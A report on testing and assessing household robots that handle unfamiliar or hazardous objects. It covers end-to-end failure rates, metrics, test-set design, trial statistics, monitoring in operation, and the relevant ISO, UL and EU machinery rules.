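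In one thought experiment, a robot is carrying a container full of water when a person steps into its path. An abrupt stop would be safe with an empty container, but with a full one it would throw water at the person. A gentler stop avoids both the collision and the spill, but only if the robot starts it earlier. The robot must therefore allow for its load before an obstacle appears, because afterward it may have no safe way to stop.

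A stationary machine on a road can be a hazard. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary 2020 Tesla Model 3 from behind in a live freeway lane and the Tesla driver died. In Florida, on the evening of 6 October 2025, a lorry clipped the Tesla and pushed it into a second lorry. In Arizona, at about 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck struck the other Tesla.

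According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Tesla's report to the US road safety regulator on a fatal Florida crash lists a driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Electrek matched the report to the crash by place, time, vehicle and outcome. Tesla had blacked out the crash description and software version, so the public doesn't know why the car stopped. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that the drivers in the two crashes may have fallen asleep, after which the system stopped the cars.

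The crashes show how dangerous it can be to stop where others expect movement, but they are not evidence that a classifier misidentified an object. A lorry travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) and braking at 5 m/s² needs about 84 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the driver reacts. A household robot faces a milder form of this problem when it stops on a staircase or in a doorway that people need as an exit.

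Tsai and colleagues propose the goal of "safe non-completion", in which the robot fails the task but leaves everything in a stable, harmless state. For the hob, that could mean putting the cylinder on a cool part of the worktop, withdrawing the arm and telling the user that the plate is still hot. The robot should find a safe place to put the object before lifting it, since it may not find one later. It should also set a time limit for any question it asks while holding the object, and put the object in that place if nobody answers in time.

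## Testing the system and judging whether it is safe enough

A robot can fail too often even if every step from the camera to the fallback does well in its own test. Suppose a robot is about to switch on a burner next to an aerosol can. Its detector finds 95% of such cans. The classifier gives 90% of the detected cans a high enough probability to affect the robot's decision. The hazard and risk calculations handle 99% of those correctly, and the controller carries out the safe action in 99% of the remaining cases. Multiplying the four rates gives 84%, so the robot would light the burner beside about one in six cans.

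Multiplying the rates gives the correct overall rate only if engineers measured each one on the cans that got through the previous step. In practice they often test the steps separately and on different images, even though steam or poor light can cause errors in several steps at once. To learn the overall rate, they have to run the whole robot and record what happens to each object.

Engineers can do these runs without real danger by using emptied aerosol cans and a hob that lights up without heating. A person must record what each object really is, so that the score doesn't depend on the robot's own labels.

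Engineers can find the cause of a failure by replacing one step's output with the correct answer. If they give the planner the true labels and the robot still comes too close to people, the classifier isn't the main problem. They should also insert wrong answers, for example by changing "aerosol can" to "mug" while the arm is moving, or by deleting the can from the detector's output. The safety filter should still keep the robot clear of the solid object.

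Guidance on testing often covers only the vision software. In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues describe an overhead camera system that monitors a robot and the person working beside it. They judge its neural network by standard measures such as accuracy and recall (the share of real objects that the network finds). These figures don't show how often the robot slows down in time, or what happens when a child or a dog enters the workspace. The system also discards any detection with a confidence below 80%, so it ignores a person detected at 79% in that frame, although later frames may correct this. Wang and colleagues warn that the method isn't certified for industrial use and shouldn't be a robot's only safety system.

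### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of objects with the correct label | Which mistakes are dangerous |
| Calibration error | Gap between stated confidence and observed frequency | Errors on rare classes |
| False alarms at 95% detection | Share of known objects flagged when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones | Which novel objects make up the missed 5% |
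| Errors against share of cases accepted | Error rate among the objects the robot handles without help, at each threshold | Confident mistakes with severe results |
| Harm-weighted misses | Every wrong action, multiplied by its loss | How much the total depends on a few events and on the chosen losses |
| Clearance violations | Share of runs or time in which the robot is closer than the true class allows | Harm that doesn't depend on distance, such as a spill |
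| Task success | Share of tasks completed | Tasks completed dangerously |

The false alarm measure, often called FPR95, has two definitions. Some researchers set the threshold so that the system detects 95% of novel objects, as in the table, and report the share of known objects it wrongly flags. Others set it so that the system accepts 95% of known objects as known, and report the share of novel objects it also accepts. An FPR95 of 20% therefore means 200 false alarms per 1,000 known objects under the first definition, but 200 missed objects per 1,000 novel ones under the second.

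Comparing the error rate with the share of objects the robot handles without help shows whether it asks for help with the right ones. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 objects. If the robot handles only the 800 objects the classifier is most confident about, and 8 of those are mislabeled, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. But all 8 errors could be dangerous ones, such as aerosol cans that the classifier confidently labeled as mugs.

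Engineers should report clearance violations together with task success, because a robot that never moves doesn't violate any clearance. In tests of CoSMO, for instance, a uniform margin led to about as few collisions as class-specific margins but fewer completed journeys. Engineers should also report the depth and duration of each violation, since one centimetre for a tenth of a second is very different from 40 centimetres for a minute.

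### A more accurate classifier that does more harm

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the same 900 mugs, 80 plastic bottles and 20 aerosol cans. The robot puts everything labelled "mug" on the hob and asks about the rest. As in the earlier example, the loss is 10 for a melted bottle, 1,000 for a burst can and 5 for a question. The only mistakes are bottles and cans labelled "mug", and mugs that classifier B labels "can".

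| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs labelled "mug" | 900 of 900 | 850 of 900 |
| Bottles labelled "mug" | 10 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Cans labelled "mug" | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Loss from objects on the hob | 10,100 | 1,100 |
| Loss from questions | 400 | 695 |
| Total loss | 10,500 | 1,795 |

Classifier B makes three times as many mistakes as A, but its total loss is about a sixth as large. Most of its mistakes lead only to an unnecessary question about a mug. B is the better choice as long as the loss for a burst can is above about 33, or just over three times the loss for a melted bottle.

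Twenty cans are enough to show that B misses fewer cans than A, but not that B is safe. With 1 miss in 20, the 95% confidence interval for B's true miss rate extends to about 25%.

### Building the test set

In their guidance on shared workspaces, Wang and colleagues suggest randomly splitting the available images, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. A random split mostly tests the network on images similar to those it was trained on, so a robot that will meet unfamiliar objects also needs to be tested on harder cases.

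A look-alike pair consists of a harmless object and a dangerous one that resembles it, such as a soda can and an aerosol can, or a water bottle and a bottle of bleach. The robot passes a pair only if it handles both objects correctly, because otherwise a robot that refused everything would get full marks for safety. Some pairs look identical to a camera, such as two closed mugs when only one holds boiling water. For these pairs, the engineer should decide before the test that the correct response is to ask, or to treat both objects as dangerous.

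Testing the robot on altered versions of known objects, such as a mug without its handle or a dented aerosol can with its label torn off, shows whether the classifier relies on one feature. Because the correct label stays the same, these tests also show how often the robot mistakes an unusual example for a new class. Labeling the damaged mug "unknown" leads the robot to ask an unnecessary question, while labeling the damaged can "mug" could cause an injury.

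Engineers should test clutter and lighting separately, because changing one condition at a time helps to identify the cause of a failure. They can place the same objects behind or against others in one set of trials, then use dim light, glare and steam in another. Some trials should combine conditions, because a robot may handle clutter or steam alone but fail when both are present.

For novel objects, engineers again use classes left out of training. These held-out classes only imitate truly novel objects, for several reasons:

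- Somebody had to think of them. The objects that nobody thought of are missing from the test for the same reason that they are missing from the training data.
- They often come from the same image collection as the known classes, with similar cameras, backgrounds and framing.
- The network may have seen them anyway. Many robots use models that other organisations trained on huge collections of internet images, and a class missing from the robot's own list may be common there.
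- Once engineers have used them to choose a threshold, the detector is adapted to them.

Engineers can reduce these problems by keeping a second group of held-out classes that nobody uses before the final test. They can also ask people outside the team to bring objects from their kitchens and garages. They should report results for the worst-performing group of objects as well as the average.

### How many clean trials are enough

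If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

A system with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Because that result would be even less likely at a higher rate, statisticians describe 1% as the upper limit with 95% confidence after 300 trials without a failure. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Each failure raises the number of trials needed.

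| Failures seen | Trials needed for a limit of 1% | Trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

Engineers should set the number of trials in advance, since stopping as soon as the results look good makes the limit too low. If they change the software after a failure, they should restart the count, because the earlier successes came from a different system.

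The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an engineer tests 10 aerosol cans 30 times each and sees no failures. If the correlation between trials with the same can is 0.5, the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 19 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 14% instead of 1%. Testing 300 different cans once each would give much stronger evidence, provided the cans and conditions are like those in real homes.

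Even 3,000 trials without a failure may be too few. A robot that handles 20 objects a day near a hob handles 7,300 a year, so a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about seven failures a year. To show that it fails less than once in ten years, engineers would need about 219,000 trials with ordinary objects and no failures.

Testing mainly with dangerous objects reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose 1 in 100 objects near the hob is an aerosol can. Then 300 trials with different cans, all without a failure, put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for cans, so failures involving cans would occur with at most 1 in 10,000 objects overall. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen objects would take 30,000 trials. This calculation depends on the estimate that 1 in 100 objects is a can, and the trials provide no evidence about hazards that were not tested.

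### Signs of trouble in operation

With the base rate and detector used earlier, a robot should flag about 67 of every 1,000 objects, 18 of them novel. If the kitchen gets darker in winter and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the robot flags 214 objects, but still only 18 are novel. Because 11 of every 12 alarms are now false, the robot keeps stopping needlessly, and operators start to override it or switch the check off. Fear of false alarms can also lead developers to weaken a safety function, as it did with the one-second braking delay in Uber's test car in Tempe.

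The robot's records can contain signs that operators have stopped checking, such as overriding nearly every stop and answering questions within a second. A high override rate could also mean that the robot is too cautious. A supervisor can find out which by occasionally placing an emptied aerosol can on the worktop and seeing whether the operator approves heating it.

An estimate that is too low for the probability that an object is unknown is harder to notice than one that is too high, because the robot works smoothly until an accident. If the detector flags none of 1,000 objects when about 67 flags are normal, it is probably broken or its threshold is wrong. A normal number of flags doesn't prove that the detector works, since they could all be false alarms.

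Engineers can check the robot's estimates by having a person identify a random sample of the objects it has handled, including those it did not flag as unknown. The robot's estimated probabilities that each object is unknown should add up to roughly the number of novel objects in the sample. If they add up to 20 and the person finds 60, the estimates are too low by a factor of three overall. Engineers should repeat the comparison for each room, lighting condition and hazard, because overestimates in some cases can cancel out underestimates in others.

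### What the standards cover

The standard closest to this problem applies to cars. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a system's specification or performance falls short. A classifier that runs as designed but mistakes a can for a mug would fit this description. The standard sorts driving situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous. But the standard excludes hazards such as fire, heat and flammability unless the vehicle's intended function directly causes them. ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft, applies the approach to diggers and similar machines.

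ISO (2024) also published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers how to apply ISO 26262, the series of standards on electronic faults in vehicles, when developing AI systems.

UL's standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). A household robot's developer could write a safety case that includes an argument about unfamiliar objects.

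ISO 13482 is the most relevant standard for a household robot. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial robots, including their physical contact with people. ISO lists this edition as a final draft, but the certification company Intertek already refers to a 2026 standard on its page *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Anyone relying on the standard should check which edition is in force.

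ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety means that protective functions, such as an automatic stop, work reliably when needed. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* is meant to set common requirements for service and industrial robots.

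ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes how developers can use AI inside a safety function or use a conventional safety function to guard equipment that AI controls. A filter that uses only a depth sensor to keep the robot away from every solid surface is an example of the second arrangement. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it doesn't set requirements. ISO/IEC plans to set them in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which belongs to a specification called TS 22440.

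| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | 2022 edition in force; ISO reached the working-draft stage of a revision in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without human supervision | Third edition, from March 2023 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; replacement listed as a final draft |
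| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | 2025 edition published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same, with requirements, guidance and examples | In development; comments on the examples in ISO/IEC's Part 3 closed in April 2026 |

The published summaries of these documents don't mention objects outside a classifier's list of categories, and they set no limit on how often a robot may misjudge one. The detailed clauses may cover these points, so an assessor should check the full text.

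### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has several rules that are relevant to unidentified objects. Some apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the law uses in connection with machine learning.

- The manufacturer must assess the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Removing a hazard comes before guarding against it, and warning the user comes last.
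- The control system of a self-evolving machine must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on safety decisions made by software and keep them for one year.
- An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone or have devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" that could create a risk. The risk assessment may call for both.
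- Where a remote supervisor is relevant, the machine must alert that person to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.

The Regulation's rule on obstacles applies whether or not the robot recognises them. A wheeled robot could comply by detecting an unfamiliar box and keeping clear of it. But an aerosol can in the robot's gripper isn't an obstacle, and the Regulation has no specific rule for what a robot should do with an object it can't identify.

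The general duties apply under the conditions the manufacturer foresees and in "foreseeable abnormal situations". A manufacturer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular gas cartridge. An assessor could reply that a household robot will certainly meet some unfamiliar objects, so the risk assessment should cover them even if nobody can list them.

It can also be unclear whether the Regulation covers a given robot. The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules, and a company might classify its home robot as one of these. For machines the Regulation does cover, an outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. People could dispute whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the robot is sold.

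A further change, which took effect on 27 July 2026, will move the main technical requirements of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems in machines into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Detailed European standards for AI under the Regulation aren't available yet, but its basic safety requirements will apply without them.

The UK government expects few current machines to count as high-risk, according to a memorandum reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) for Northern Ireland. A machine counts as high-risk only if its AI serves a safety purpose or would endanger people by failing, and the machine belongs to a category subject to outside assessment. AI that only adds convenience doesn't count. A classifier that decides where to put the dishes meets the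 first condition if its mistakes can put an aerosol can on a hob, even though it may look like a convenience.

### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the whole robot mishandle dangerous objects? | Complete runs, scored by what each object really was |
| How many different objects support that figure? | A list of objects, repeats and failures for the current software version |
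| Where does the unknown probability come from? | Detection and false alarm rates on unused held-out classes, and a count of novel objects in similar places |
| Who chose the loss for an unknown object? | The loss matrix, the reasons for its values, and results with a loss ten times higher |
| What happens when a label is wrong or missing? | Runs in which engineers changed or deleted labels on purpose |
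| What does the robot do if nobody answers its question? | Recorded runs in which it was holding an object near a hazard |
| Do people still check its warnings? | Override rates, response times and results with planted objects |
| Does the legal risk assessment cover unfamiliar objects? | The relevant entry, the protective measures and any outside assessment |
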